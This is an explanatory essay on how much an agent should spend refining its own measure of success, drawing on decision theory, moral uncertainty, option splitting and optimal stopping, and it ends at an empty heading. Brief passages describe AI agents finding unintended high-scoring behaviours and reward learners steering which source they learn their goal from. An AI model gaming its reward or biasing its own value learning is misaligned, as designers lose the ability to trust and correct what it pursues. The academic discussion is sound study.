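# How much an agent should invest in refining its own measure of success

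## What does it mean to refine one's own measure of success?

An agent, whether a person, an organisation or a computer program, can rarely observe directly how well it is achieving what it ultimately wants. It relies on a measure of success, which can be wrong. Philosophers, economists, decision theorists and AI researchers have all asked how many resources an agent should devote to improving its measure before or while acting on it.

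A health charity has money for one of two programmes. The infection programme treats a disease that usually kills; its patients survive, but many have a lasting disability. The pain programme treats a condition that hardly ever kills but leaves people unable to work for decades. The charity has always reported the years of life it adds, and by that measure the infection programme does better. Some trustees suspect that, if they thought about it properly, they would care about years in good health, in which case the pain programme probably does better. The trustees could choose now, or they could first interview patients, pay for a study and debate the question over several meetings.

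The charity's *true objective* is the standard that would determine how well it had done if someone could measure its success without error. The trustees do not know what that standard is, but it may be years of life, years in good health, or some mixture. Their *proxy* is the measure they use instead, currently years of life as estimated from clinic records. *Refinement* means spending resources to make the proxy a better guide to the true objective, so the study and the meetings both count.

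Both programmes have uncertain outcomes, since a clinic may lose its staff or an infection may spread further than forecast. The standard rule for such choices is to maximise *expected utility*, the average value of an option over its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The economist Herbert Simon stated the rule formally in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). If V(s) is the value of outcome s, and P(s) is the probability that option a leads to s, the agent picks the option with the largest sum of V(s) × P(s). The charity's trouble is mostly with V, since it may have decent probabilities and still not know what number to put on a year lived with a disability. The list of outcomes can also omit what actually happens. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026), a treatment of the same rule, opens with a passage on the economist Shackle, who held that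 people weigh only the outcomes they have imagined and think possible.

AI researchers more often speak of reward. A *reward function* is a rule that gives a number to each outcome or history, and the agent tries to make that number large. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines it over complete histories, which contain all the agent's actions and the observations that followed them. For the charity, one reward function would calculate the years of life gained from the full record of a programme, and another would calculate the healthy years gained. A *reward model* is a learned estimate of a reward function. The charity could build one by showing several hundred patients pairs of outcomes, asking which they would prefer, and fitting a formula to the answers. Armstrong and colleagues describe how AI designers came to want such models.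 A designer starts with a simple proxy, sees the agent find an easy behaviour that scores well but that nobody intended, adds a requirement, and repeats the process. Learning the reward from people looked like a way to avoid writing it all by hand.

The charity may not have a true objective at all. *Dewey's Independent Factors in Moral Action* (Fesmire, 2020) reports that the philosopher John Dewey came to see aspiration, obligation and other people's approval as separate sources of moral demands, with no single principle to rank them. Fesmire gives the example of a university assigning teaching duties, which can increase total happiness by accepting some unfairness, or be strictly fair and accept some unhappiness. On Dewey's view, there may be no hidden ranking for a study to uncover. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2018) draws on a similar difficulty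 to argue against giving a highly capable AI system a single utility function.

Most of the vocabulary still applies when an agent has no final ranking of its values. A charity without such a ranking can still discover that its records leave out many deaths, or that it has overlooked an option that does better on everything it cares about. But if no correct exchange rate between life and health exists, the charity cannot find one, however much it spends.

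### What "improving the measure" can mean

Suppose the trustees have settled on years of life as their goal. Their clinic records omit people who die at home, so their estimate is inaccurate, and a household survey would correct it. Here, refinement means improving accuracy, because the agent knows its goal but has trouble measuring it. Simon discussed a similar case, in which the agent knows the value of every outcome but not which outcomes each option leads to, and can gather information to narrow them down. If gathering information takes resources, the agent has to decide "how far the mapping is to be refined".

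The trustees must also find out which of several goals is the right one, for example whether a year with a disability should count for as much as a healthy one. Even a good household survey can't settle that. Armstrong and colleagues use the example of a child who is torn between a reward function for becoming a banker and one for becoming a doctor, and who decides by asking a parent. In the 1970s, the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot developed a statistical model of this kind of problem. In their model, the agent's utility function contains an unknown parameter, and the agent learns its value from experience, much as a statistician estimates an average from a sample. The agent has the candidate goals from the start, and learning changes how much weight it gives each one.

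The remaining sense of refinement is describing one's options in finer detail, since an agent may describe them so coarsely that it cannot see what it values in them. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) illustrates this with an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange they have found. They can divide it or fight over it, and either way one person's gain looks like the other's loss. Then they think, or talk, and realise that "divide the orange" covers several possible divisions. The arborist wants the seeds to propagate the tree, and the baker wants the rind for pastry. Giving the arborist the seeds and the baker the rind is better for both than the vague half-and-half division they had in mind.

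In the formal model, the agent starts with an act A, notices that it could carry out A in way B₁ or way B₂, and replaces "A" on its list of options with "A and B₁" and "A and B₂". It then gives each new option its own value. London and Mohseni use Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker's version of decision theory, which treats acts, states of the world and consequences all as propositions, so that the agent can keep splitting any of them.

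The charity could do the same with "treat the infection", which covers both treating people in the first days of illness and treating them weeks later. If early patients mostly recover without a disability, a programme of early treatment might beat the pain programme on both years of life and healthy years, and the trustees would not have to decide how to weigh one against the other. But a finer description can also lengthen the list of options without resolving the conflict.

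Part of what the trustees have learned is a medical fact, the link between early treatment and disability. But they have also stopped giving one number to two things they value differently. London and Mohseni distinguish this from a change of taste, because the agent spells out commitments it already has rather than acquiring new ones. In practice the two will often be hard to tell apart, since people tend to notice what they care about when some fact makes it relevant.

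Spending on one kind of improvement does little for the others. If a charity is unsure what its goal is and buys better mortality data, it gets a more precise proxy that may not guide it any better. If its trustees instead spend six months debating how much a healthy year of life is worth, the charity will still undercount deaths that happen at home.

### What refinement costs

Refinement directly uses some of the agent's resources. The charity spends money on survey fees and interviewers' wages. A learning system uses computation and *queries*, which are paid requests for information about the reward, such as a question to a person.

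Delay can do harm even when refining the measure uses no resources other than time. People with the infection go on dying while the trustees deliberate. In one of Simon's examples, someone selling a house must accept or refuse each offer before the next arrives, so a seller who is still working out what price would be satisfactory can lose a buyer. If nothing is urgent, delay may do no harm.

Refinement also takes effort away from pursuing the goal. A nurse who spends the week interviewing patients is not treating them. The charity pays the nurse the same wage either way, so the lost treatment time may not appear in any budget and is easy to overlook.

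London and Mohseni treat everything that a round of refinement uses up as a single fixed cost. That is reasonable for proving a theorem, but it obscures the practical difference between money and time. A donor can cover the survey fees, and perhaps hire another nurse, but can't give back a month to patients who needed treatment during it.

An agent can sometimes refine its measure of success while pursuing its goal, however. Simon observed that a creature does not know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some, so part of the pay-off from choosing cheese is information about the pay-off function. Cyert and DeGroot (1987), in *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility*, call such early exploration an investment with a pay-off in information, and note that an agent that invests more in the early periods can determine the form of its utility function sooner. The charity could run both programmes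 on a small scale for a year and listen to the patients. It would then treat people and refine its measure with the same money, though some of that money would go to whichever programme turns out to be worse.

All of this assumes that the agent can put figures on its costs, which Simon thought it generally cannot. He wrote that one could speak of an optimal degree of persistence in searching if pay-offs and the cost of search were measurable in the same units, but real agents usually know neither the costs nor the weights they would need to compare different kinds of pay-off.

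### Using the measure to judge its own improvement

So far refinement may look like any other purchase of information. The difference appears when the agent asks whether the purchase was worth making.

The trustees can judge the household survey by a fixed standard, namely whether it led to more years of life than its fee would have bought in treatment. Now suppose that they deliberate instead, move from counting years of life to counting years in good health, and switch to the pain programme. Deliberating was a mistake if they count years of life, because they paid for meetings and then saved fewer years, but it was worthwhile if they count healthy years. The charity has to use a measure of success to decide whether improving its measure was worthwhile, and its old and new measures give opposite answers.

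In some cases the disagreement is harmless. If the charity's job is to carry out what its founders intended, then their intention is a fact, and reading their letters to discover it is ordinary research. Armstrong and colleagues treat this as the desirable case for an AI system. When the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent does not control, learning it resembles ordinary Bayesian updating, in which probabilities are revised in light of evidence. A child whose parents agree about careers can only find out what they both think, whereas a child whose parents disagree can choose the answer by choosing which parent to ask.

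According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, John Dewey held that people should treat their value judgments as provisional and test them by acting on them, to see whether they value the results as they had predicted. The entry's example is a lover of ice cream who cannot digest lactose. She works out that ice cream causes her stomach aches, considers giving it up or taking pills, and comes to want the lactose-free kind. Her dislike of stomach aches is enough to correct her taste for ice cream, so she doesn't need a standard from outside her own likes and dislikes.

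One part of a measure can serve as a check on another, so the reasoning is less circular than it first appears. Trustees who adopt healthy years as their goal, and then find that they cannot bear to turn away people dying of a curable infection, have learned something about their new measure. But this kind of test must be repeated, and the agent must be willing to let the results count against the new judgment. A charity that makes one large, irreversible grant has no chance to repeat the test. London and Mohseni avoid the clash by asking, before refinement starts, whether the agent expects it to be worth the investment, under a condition on how the agent may expect its valuations to change.

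An agent that decides how much effort to put into refining its measure can also engage in *self-serving refinement*, which means choosing how much to refine, in which direction, or when to stop in order to get the verdict it wants. Trustees would be doing this if they ended the patient interviews as soon as a majority favoured the programme they already liked.

### Where the question comes from

John Dewey and James Tufts published their textbook *Ethics* in 1908, and Dewey substantially reorganised his part for the 1932 edition (Beckman, 1999, *Philosophy 170 Course Notes*). In the later edition, they distinguished a person who knows what is best but fails to do it from a person who does not know how to reconcile competing values. Willpower may help the first person, but the second needs reflection, which Dewey and Tufts did not formally model.

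Two decades later, Simon modelled agents with limits, chiefly on information and computation. His agent looks for an option that is good enough instead of calculating the best one. He saw that values may lack a common denominator, as when someone compares two jobs on salary, climate and prestige, and his model handles this by having the agent set a satisfactory level for each value separately. He also mentioned that an agent may not know how much it likes cheese until it has eaten some, but he didn't try to formalise this. March (1978), in *Bounded Rationality, Ambiguity, and the Engineering of Choice*, described the resulting gap. Rational choice requires guesses about both future consequences and future preferences, and the theory of bounded rationality had developed around the guess about consequences.

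The philosopher Isaac Levi (1986) challenged the assumption behind the neglect, which is that people already know what is good and need only better forecasts and stronger wills. He began *Hard Choices* with Adam, who supposedly gained this knowledge for himself and his descendants by eating the fruit. Levi thought the assumption was as arrogant as claiming to know everything about nature. He also denied that an agent must finish inquiring into what is good before it acts. People often have to choose while their values conflict, and in his view a rational act then has to be only "admissible", not optimal. The charity could therefore choose an admissible option instead of holding more meetings.

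The question entered AI research through a concern about design. According to LessWrong's *Value learning*, Daniel Dewey argued in 2011 that a system built only to maximise a reward signal could diverge from what its designers valued. He proposed giving the agent several possible utility functions, weighted by probability, instead of one fixed in advance. Such an agent can learn about its own goal, and it may also have preferences about what it learns. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) set out conditions under which those preferences become a problem, and Armstrong's 2020 work with Leike and others extended the analysis to agents that learn a reward function while pursuing it. London and Mohseni have since used decision theory to recommend that agents treat their utility functions as hypotheses open to revision.

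These lines of work leave open how much refinement is worthwhile for anyone in the trustees' position, given the resources it takes and what the agent could have done instead. They also leave open when to trust the agent's own choice of how much effort to spend, since the agent makes that choice using the measure it is supposed to be improving.

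## Why would an agent gain from learning more about its own objective?

The most practical reason for an agent to learn more about its objective is that it may then make a better choice. If the charity's trustees would fund the infection programme whatever the patients told them, interviewing the patients would not help anyone. Decision theorists first developed this idea for ordinary facts, such as whether it will rain tomorrow. Much of their reasoning also applies to an agent that is unsure of its objective, but only with important extra assumptions.

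### Free information before a choice

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that free information cannot lower an agent's expected utility, provided the agent sees the information before choosing and picks the option it then expects to be best. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, according to the philosopher Brian Skyrms in *The Value of Knowledge*. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) draws attention to a neglected forerunner from 1931.

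The theorem applies only to free information. Ahmed and Salow's *Don't Look Now* explains that information is free only if getting it takes no money or time and means giving up no other opportunities, so the theorem gives nobody a reason to read everything on a subject before acting.

The proof compares two ways of choosing. Suppose the agent can see a signal, such as an expert's opinion, before it picks an act. Write P(e) for the probability of signal e, and EU(a | e) for the expected utility of act a given that signal. An agent that chooses without looking must settle on one act for all the signals, so the best it can expect is

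max over acts of [ Σ P(e) × EU(a | e) ],

where Σ adds up over the possible signals. An agent that looks can pick a different act for each signal, and expects

Σ P(e) × [ max over acts of EU(a | e) ].

Leaving aside the time and resources it takes to look, an agent never expects to do worse by looking before it chooses. Whatever signal it sees, its best act is at least as good as the one it would have chosen blind, since it can always ignore the signal. The *value of information* is how much better the agent expects to do if it learns something before it chooses. This value is above zero whenever some possible signal would lead the agent to a better act than its blind choice. Ahmed and Salow compare this to income tax. A government that can set the best tax regime for each American state will raise total income at least as much as one that must impose a single regime on all fifty.

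The guarantee depends on several conditions. Gathering information must not change the facts that determine how the agent's acts turn out. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, is sure it is dry because he lit it a little while ago, but lighting it used it up. The agent's choice of act must not change the probabilities of the relevant facts either. The agent must be certain that it will revise its probabilities correctly and then choose well. Its utilities must also stay fixed while it learns, an assumption that the philosopher Sven Neth makes explicit in *Rational Aversion to Information*. There is also a technical condition on the agent's starting probabilities. Even when all these conditions hold, the guarantee concerns only what the agent expects. A good expert is sometimes wrong, so the agent may end up worse off for having asked.

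### What one consultation is worth

The agent can apply the theorem to objectives by assigning a probability to "years of life is the right objective", as it would to any other unknown fact, much as in Cyert and DeGroot's model. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) treats ethical claims the same way, and uses "moral information" to mean anything that should change a person's fundamental moral beliefs.

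Suppose the trustees give years of life and years in good health a probability of one half each of being the right measure, and value the two programmes as follows.

| | If years of life is the objective | If years in good health is the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Programme A (infection) | 10 | 2 |
| Programme B (pain) | 4 | 8 |

If the trustees act now, they expect 6 from either programme. If they could first find out for certain which objective is right, they would choose A half the time and get 10, and choose B the other half and get 8. That averages 9, so full knowledge is worth 3.

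Now suppose the trustees can hold one consultation, which identifies the right objective 80% of the time. If the answer is years of life, they should give that objective a probability of 0.8. A is then worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4, and B only 4.8. If the answer is good health, B is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 4 = 7.2, and A only 3.6. The two answers are equally likely, so the trustees expect 7.8 if they consult before choosing, which is 1.8 more than if they choose without consulting.

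Because these trustees start out exactly undecided, any consultation more accurate than a coin toss is worth something to them. An agent with a clear favourite needs better evidence. MacAskill and colleagues describe the leader of a foundation with $10 million to give. A malaria charity would use the money to provide 100,000 years of healthy human life. A campaign to get laying hens out of cages would improve a year of life for 380 million hens. She is 99% sure that this improvement has no value, and gives a 1% chance to each hen's improved year being worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. The hen campaign therefore has an expected value of 38,000 healthy human years, so she favours the malaria charity.

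Even so, certainty about the hens would be worth 37,000 human years to her, or $3.7 million at the malaria charity's prices, because there is a 1% chance of finding an option 38 times better. If she instead relies on the balance of philosophical argument and expects it to be right 90% of the time, the value falls to about $2.3 million. At 75% it is about $300,000, and at 70% it is zero, because she would still choose malaria even if the arguments favoured the hens.

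MacAskill and colleagues invented the probabilities in this example to show that moral information can be worth a large share of a budget. The example also shows how fragile such estimates are, because a five-point difference in the reliability of moral philosophy changes the value of the information from $300,000 to nothing, and nobody knows that reliability so precisely. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that people estimate it by asking how often past study changed their minds and how much it improved their decisions. The philosopher Christian Tarsney objected that frequent changes of mind may be a sign of overconfidence. They accept that people often overreact to new moral arguments, but add that self-serving bias and conformity also stop people changing their minds when they should.

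### The two objectives need a common scale

All these sums add numbers from one objective to numbers from another. That makes sense only if one unit in the left column of the charity's table matters as much as one unit in the right column, and nothing in either objective guarantees this.

Suppose the trustees decide they have understated the stakes in good health, and multiply that column by five. Programme A is now worth 10 or 10, and Programme B is worth 4 or 40. Each objective still ranks the programmes as before, and its probability is still one half. But before learning anything more, the trustees now favour B, which has an expected value of 22 against 10 for A. Full knowledge is still worth 3, since half the time they would switch to A and gain 6. The 80% consultation is now worth nothing, because they would choose B whatever the answer. Even if the answer is years of life, B has an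 expected value of 11.2 against 10 for A. With these numbers, the consultation has some value only if the multiplier is between a quarter and four.

The choice depends only on the gaps between programmes, so adding the same amount to both entries in a column would make no difference. The trustees have to say how the gap of 6 in one column compares with the gap of 6 in the other, but they don't have to say how good a year of life is in absolute terms.

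MacAskill and colleagues run into the same problem with vegetarianism. In a simple version of ordinary morality, animal welfare has a ten-thousandth of the weight of human welfare. Someone could make the two weights equal either by raising the weight for animals or by lowering the weight for humans. In their example, eating chicken is worth 99 on the ordinary view. If the weight for animals is raised, it is worth −9,900, so an uncertain diner risks a grave wrong. If the weight for humans is lowered, it is worth −0.99, and the diner can more or less ignore the risk. MacAskill and colleagues regard these as two different theories, each of which a person may find plausible to some degree.

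That is a reasonable way to keep calculating, but the person then has to assign a probability to each scale, and the high-stakes one will tend to have the most influence on the result. This problem doesn't arise in the foundation example because a year of human life is assumed to have the same value on both views. If everything counted for a tenth as much on the view that favours hens, certainty would be worth $370,000 instead of $3.7 million.

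### Splitting an option into finer ones

London and Mohseni offer a different reason to refine, one that doesn't start from a list of rival objectives. Their agent can split an option A into two versions, such as early and late treatment of the infection. Before the split, it doesn't know the versions' values, u₁ and u₂, so the model gives it probabilities over the possible values. The model also includes a weight q, the probability that the agent would carry out the first version, given that it does A.

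London and Mohseni impose two conditions. Under the *Refinement Reflection Principle*, the value that the agent gives A today must equal the value that it expects to give A after thinking it through:

U(A) = expected value of [ q × u₁ + (1 − q) × u₂ ].

An agent that expects to value an option less after examining it closely should therefore lower its estimate of the option now. The other condition, *refinement uncertainty*, is that the agent thinks the two versions might differ in value.

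London and Mohseni prove that, under these conditions and ignoring costs, splitting a top-ranked option strictly raises the expected value of the agent's best choice. They derive a separate stopping rule to account for costs. The proof uses the fact that the larger of two numbers is never below their weighted average, and is above it if the numbers differ and both weights are positive. Refinement uncertainty means u₁ and u₂ have some chance of differing, so the expected value of the better version exceeds the expected weighted average of the two. That expected average equals the agent's current estimate of A's value, by the Reflection Principle.

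For example, suppose the trustees value the infection programme at 6. They think there is a 50% chance that early and late treatment are both worth 6, and a 50% chance that one is worth 9 and the other 3. Weighted equally, the two treatments average 6 in either case. But if the trustees can find out which is better before they choose, they expect 7.5, the average of 6 and 9.

The same idea applies when two people bargain over an orange. London and Mohseni use John Nash's model of bargaining, in which the parties agree on the division that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. While the arborist and the baker see only "the orange", each gets half. Once they bargain over seeds and rind separately, the arborist can take all the seeds and the baker all the rind, which doubles both pay-offs. More generally, London and Mohseni conclude that both parties should expect to gain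 from distinguishing the parts as long as they might turn out to care about them in different proportions.

Their proof of the general result, though, relies on the claim that Nash's solution never leaves anyone with less when more deals become possible, which is false in general. Suppose two parties get nothing without a deal, and can agree on any mixture of the pay-offs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75). Nash's solution gives them 0.75 each. If (1, 0.7) also becomes possible, the solution becomes (1, 0.7), and one party loses 0.05. The orange example doesn't depend on the claim, and the result may well hold in the symmetric cases that London and Mohseni study. But a negotiator can't assume that a finer description of the deal will always help.

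Splitting can also avoid the common-scale problem. If early treatment turned out to be worth 11 by years of life and 9 by healthy years, it would beat both of the charity's original programmes at any exchange rate. London and Mohseni prove that an agent torn between two values has some chance of finding such an option. Their proof largely assumes this result, since it requires the agent's uncertainty to leave room for such an option. The result is still a useful reminder to look for a better option before arguing about weights.

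### Learning one's values or finding new options?

The proof of London and Mohseni's theorem requires two versions that may differ in value and the freedom to choose between them. It doesn't require any uncertainty about what the agent values, although they present the theorem as a guarantee about learning one's values. Trustees who are certain that their goal is years of life, but who have never considered treating people early, can meet both conditions and would also gain from the split.

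The strictly positive gain in London and Mohseni's theorem comes from having more options. If the trustees learn what early and late treatment are worth, but the clinic has to take patients as they come, they still get only the average. They may benefit if the average turns out to be so low that they switch to the pain programme, but that is the ordinary value of information, which can be zero.

If the trustees could fund the infection programme today and decide next month whom to treat first, they should already value it on the assumption that they will use the better version. Splitting the option before funding it helps when choosing the coarse option would prevent them from making that decision later, for instance because the contract fixes the mix of patients.

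The theorem still has some bearing on values. An agent can split an option in endless ways, and most of them are useless. Dividing the infection programme into patients born on odd and even dates gives the trustees more options but no benefit. To find a useful split, the agent needs some idea of what it cares about. The arborist offered the baker the rind only after noticing that the seeds were what mattered. The theorem is a good argument for describing options in the terms one cares about, but a much weaker one for spending six months on whether life matters more than health. The case for doing that still rests on the extended version of Good's theorem, including its common scale.

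### When reflection changes values

So far, reflection has been a way of finding something out. It may instead give the agent values that it didn't have before.

Suppose the trustees care only about years of life, and a month spent with patients has an even chance of converting them to valuing good health instead. If they choose now, they pick A and get 10. If they spend the month with patients first, they are equally likely to pick A or B. B is worth only 4 by their present values, so they expect an average of 7. By those values, the month leaves them 3 worse off even if it has no other drawback, though trustees who were converted would be glad of it. When the trustees were unsure of their objective, they also had an even chance of ending up on either side, but finding out was worth 3. An outside observer might see the same opinions in both cases.

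Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem in connection with large personal decisions. In *Big Decisions*, Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2006) compared decision theory to Newtonian physics, which works for middle-sized objects but fails for very small and very large ones. She thought decision theory likewise suits only middle-sized, ordinary decisions. L. A. Paul later introduced the term *transformative experience*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes as an experience that changes both what a person knows and what they prefer and plan. According to Oxford University Press's (2021) summary of Paul's view, a person deciding whether to have such an experience may have no satisfactory reasons for choosing either way, at least on the usual assumptions of decision theory.

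Parenthood is the standard example. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) notes that many parents come to prefer having had the very child they had, and that even people's higher-order preferences (their preferences about what to prefer) may differ before and after such a change. The earlier and later selves may therefore disagree about which of the two it is better to be. Richard Pettigrew proposes weighting the utilities of one's past, present and future selves and choosing the option with the highest weighted total. This gives an answer but requires a scale on which to compare the selves, so the problem with the charity's two columns also arises within one person.

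The Reflection Principle is plausible only when the agent regards its later valuation as a better-informed version of its present one. Someone who expects to be a different sort of person next year may predict next year's values perfectly and see no reason to adopt them now. London and Mohseni exclude such cases, as does Neth. That is reasonable in a proof, but the trustees have no direct way to tell whether a month of interviews will make their valuation better informed or simply change it. If they would have reached the same view after meeting different patients, or the same patients in a different order, they have probably discovered something, which is much less likely if their view depends on who spoke last.

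### When free information does harm

Good's theorem can also fail when values stay fixed. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz adapts an example from earlier work in which someone choosing between a crime novel and a biography may rationally refuse to learn who the murderer is. Knowing this would remove the suspense, which was the reason to prefer the novel.

In strategic settings, the harm comes from how other people react to the information. London and Mohseni cite the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who showed in 1971 that this can happen. Suppose two neighbours know that one of their houses will flood, but not which, and both would like to agree to share the loss. If they see a free forecast of which house will flood before they sign, the safe neighbour has no reason to agree, and both lose the insurance they wanted. The same thing could happen with objectives.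 Two camps of trustees might agree to divide the money evenly before they know what the patient interviews will show, but be unable to agree afterwards.

London and Mohseni argue that splitting options is useful even between opponents. They take a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and let one player split an act in two. Some of the new outcomes may suit both players, and the total pay-off they can expect in the best equilibrium then rises above zero. (An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player would want to abandon alone.) The result concerns the total, so it doesn't guarantee that the player who split the act will gain. It also doesn't cover chess or poker, where the rules keep the players opposed however finely they describe their moves. The proof assumes that good surprises for one player don't tend to be bad surprises for the other, which sounds optimistic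 for real enemies.

Other failures come from the agent itself. Neth points out that Good's agent is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly, and argues that a sensible agent shouldn't be. For example, if philosophical argument is only 70% reliable, the leader of the foundation should stay with malaria whatever the arguments favour. If she knows that she would be carried away and switch to the hens whenever the arguments favoured them, she would do better not to read the arguments, because reading them would lose about 3,800 years of healthy human life in expectation, even with no fee or delay.

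Ahmed and Salow describe a stranger case that may bear on introspection. A person glances at an unmarked clock face with sixty positions and can only tell where the hand is to within one position either side. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open. Two of these are even, so the evidence favours "even", which is false. The same thing happens at every position, so someone who bets on odd or even after looking will always lose. The case depends on the person not knowing exactly which positions the glance rules out, since otherwise they could work out where the hand is. Philosophers disagree about whether evidence can be like that. But people's views of their own values are often blurred in this way, and nobody has shown that introspection meets Good's conditions.

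### Uncertainty that no observation could reduce

An agent can be very unsure of its objective and still have no reason to investigate it. Suppose that no interview, study or argument could move the trustees from their even split between life and health. Their best option is then to average the two columns, so they will act exactly like trustees who are certain that each programme is worth 6. *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, an online discussion of AI agents, applies this to the idea that uncertainty about its utility function will make an AI system cautious. A system that expects no future observation to change its beliefs will maximise the weighted average of the candidate functions. The post suggests that the important quantity is *expected information gain*, roughly how far the agent expects its later beliefs to move from its present ones.

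An agent's beliefs can change without affecting anything it does. If the arguments are 70% reliable, a conclusion in the hens' favor would raise the foundation leader's probability that they matter from 1% to 2.3%, and she would still fund malaria prevention. An agent has a practical reason to investigate only if it might choose differently as a result. As a reply in the same discussion points out, it doesn't need a separate desire to understand itself. If it wants to do well by whichever objective is right, it will want to find out which one that is whenever finding out would help.

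Trustees who can never learn which objective is right can still benefit from finding better options. If early treatment is worth 11 by years of life and 9 by healthy years, its average is 10, compared with 6 for either of the original programmes, so finding it would gain them 4.

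## When does further refinement stop being worth its cost?

Refinement has costs, so even an agent that gains from it has to stop at some point. One rule is to stop when the next round's expected gain is less than its cost. This works if each round is expected to gain less than the one before, but otherwise it can make the agent stop too early.

### Comparing the next gain with the next cost

London and Mohseni prove a version of this rule for an agent that refines by splitting its options. Each round costs a fixed amount c. Δ₀ is the expected gain from the first round before subtracting the cost, Δ₁ is the gain from the next, and so on. They assume *vanishing returns*, meaning that each gain is smaller than the last and the gains shrink towards zero. If c is greater than Δ₀, the agent should never start. Otherwise it should continue through the last round whose gain is at least c, and its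 net gain is the sum of (Δᵢ − c) over the rounds it completes.

Suppose each round of refinement lowers the charity's payoff by 0.2, in the units of its payoff table. Separating early from late treatment adds 1.5, as before. If separating patients by age would then add 0.6, by clinic 0.3 and by season 0.1, the trustees should split by treatment time, age and clinic, but not by season, because that split would add less than the 0.2 its round takes away. The three splits add 2.4 and their rounds subtract 0.6, for a net gain of 1.8.

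The rule works because once a gain falls below the cost, all later gains do too, so the agent never has to look past the next round. But London and Mohseni's proof assumes the gains are fixed in advance, whereas the value of a round usually depends on what earlier rounds found. *PROSE* (2026), a paper on how networked computers choose which peers to learn from, allows for this with the condition that, along every possible continuation, the expected gain from the next step never rises and its expected cost never falls. Mathematicians call such stopping problems monotone. According to the textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, looking one step ahead is optimal in these problems, with some extra conditions if the number of steps is unlimited.

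### Searching for a bargain

Economists had used the same reasoning for shopping and job hunting. Stigler (1961), in *The Economics of Information*, imagined a market where half the sellers ask $2 and half ask $3. The lowest price a buyer finds averages $2.50 after one visit, $2.25 after two, and $2.125 after three. Each extra visit saves half as much as the one before, because it helps only if every earlier seller asked $3. Stigler argued that searching more brings diminishing returns whatever the distribution of prices. If a visit costs 10 cents, the buyer should plan on three, and will spend $2.425 on average including the visits.

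That plan wastes effort when the first seller asks $2. The job seeker in McCall (1970), *Economics of Information and Job Search*, instead accepts the first offer above the value at which the expected gain from waiting for one more offer equals the cost of waiting. Stigler's buyer could likewise keep visiting sellers until one asks $2. On average, this takes two visits and brings the total down to $2.20.

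Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, extended the idea to options that differ in cost, delay and possible reward. His searcher, Pandora, pays to open boxes one at a time and keeps the best reward she finds. A box's *reservation price* is the sure reward that would leave her indifferent between taking it and opening the box. She should open boxes in descending order of reservation price, and stop when the best reward she has found exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

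The resulting order can start with the option that is worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, an organisation can develop two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with a probability of 0.2 and otherwise nothing. At an interest rate of 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. Yet the organisation should start with omega, because the expected value is then 56.3, compared with 55.9 if it starts with alpha. If omega succeeds, the organisation can skip alpha, whereas if alpha comes first and saves only 55, omega is still worth trying.

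An agent with several ways to refine its measure might similarly start with one that is unlikely to succeed but would end the inquiry if it did. Weitzman's rule doesn't apply directly, though, because it assumes that opening one box reveals nothing about the others, whereas one study of a moral question is evidence about what another will find. The rule also assumes that Pandora must open a box before taking it, but a charity can fund a programme it has never studied. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, shows that being able to take an unopened box can change both the order of search and when to stop.

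### A consultation that is worth nothing on its own

The charity's consultations violate the assumption of diminishing gains. Suppose the trustees still give the two objectives equal probability and can hold several independent consultations, each right 80% of the time. With the payoffs used before, the right programme is worth 9 on average and the wrong one 3. If they follow the majority, and choose either programme after a tie, they can expect the following.

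| Consultations | Chance of choosing correctly | Expected value before fees | Gain from the last one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6 | – |
| 1 | 80% | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 80% | 7.8 | 0 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 8.376 | 0.576 |
| 4 | 89.6% | 8.376 | 0 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 8.652 | 0.276 |

The second consultation can't improve the choice. If it agrees with the first, the trustees keep their choice. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and both programmes are again worth 6, so the trustees gain nothing by switching. A third consultation can break that tie.

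If each consultation has a fee of 0.2, trustees who look only one step ahead will buy one, see that the next is worth less than its fee, and stop with a net of 7.6. They would do better to buy a second, and then a third only if the first two disagree. That happens with probability 0.32, so they buy 2.32 consultations on average and net about 7.91. The best rule is to continue until one answer leads by two, which takes 2.94 consultations on average and nets about 8.06.

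Looking two consultations ahead is enough to find this rule. Two more consultations could reverse the choice if one answer leads by one, but could at most produce a tie if it leads by two.

Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, developed in the 1940s, addresses such problems. It compares the probabilities that two hypotheses assign to the observations so far, and stops when the ratio between them is high or low enough. It doesn't require each observation to be worthwhile on its own. In the charity's case, each consultation multiplies or divides the odds on an objective by four, so a lead of two means odds of 16 to 1. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948) that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. If the trustees had to fix the number of consultations in advance, they would need five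 to reduce their chance of error to about 6%. Stopping at a lead of two gives almost the same chance of error with an average of 2.94 consultations.

Wald's test does not determine how much error to accept. In *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, Arrow, Blackwell and Girshick (1949) weighed the loss from acting wrongly against the cost of further sampling, which also determines the acceptable error. They gave explicit solutions for two actions and a constant cost per observation, which is the trustees' situation.

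### Why a little information can be worthless

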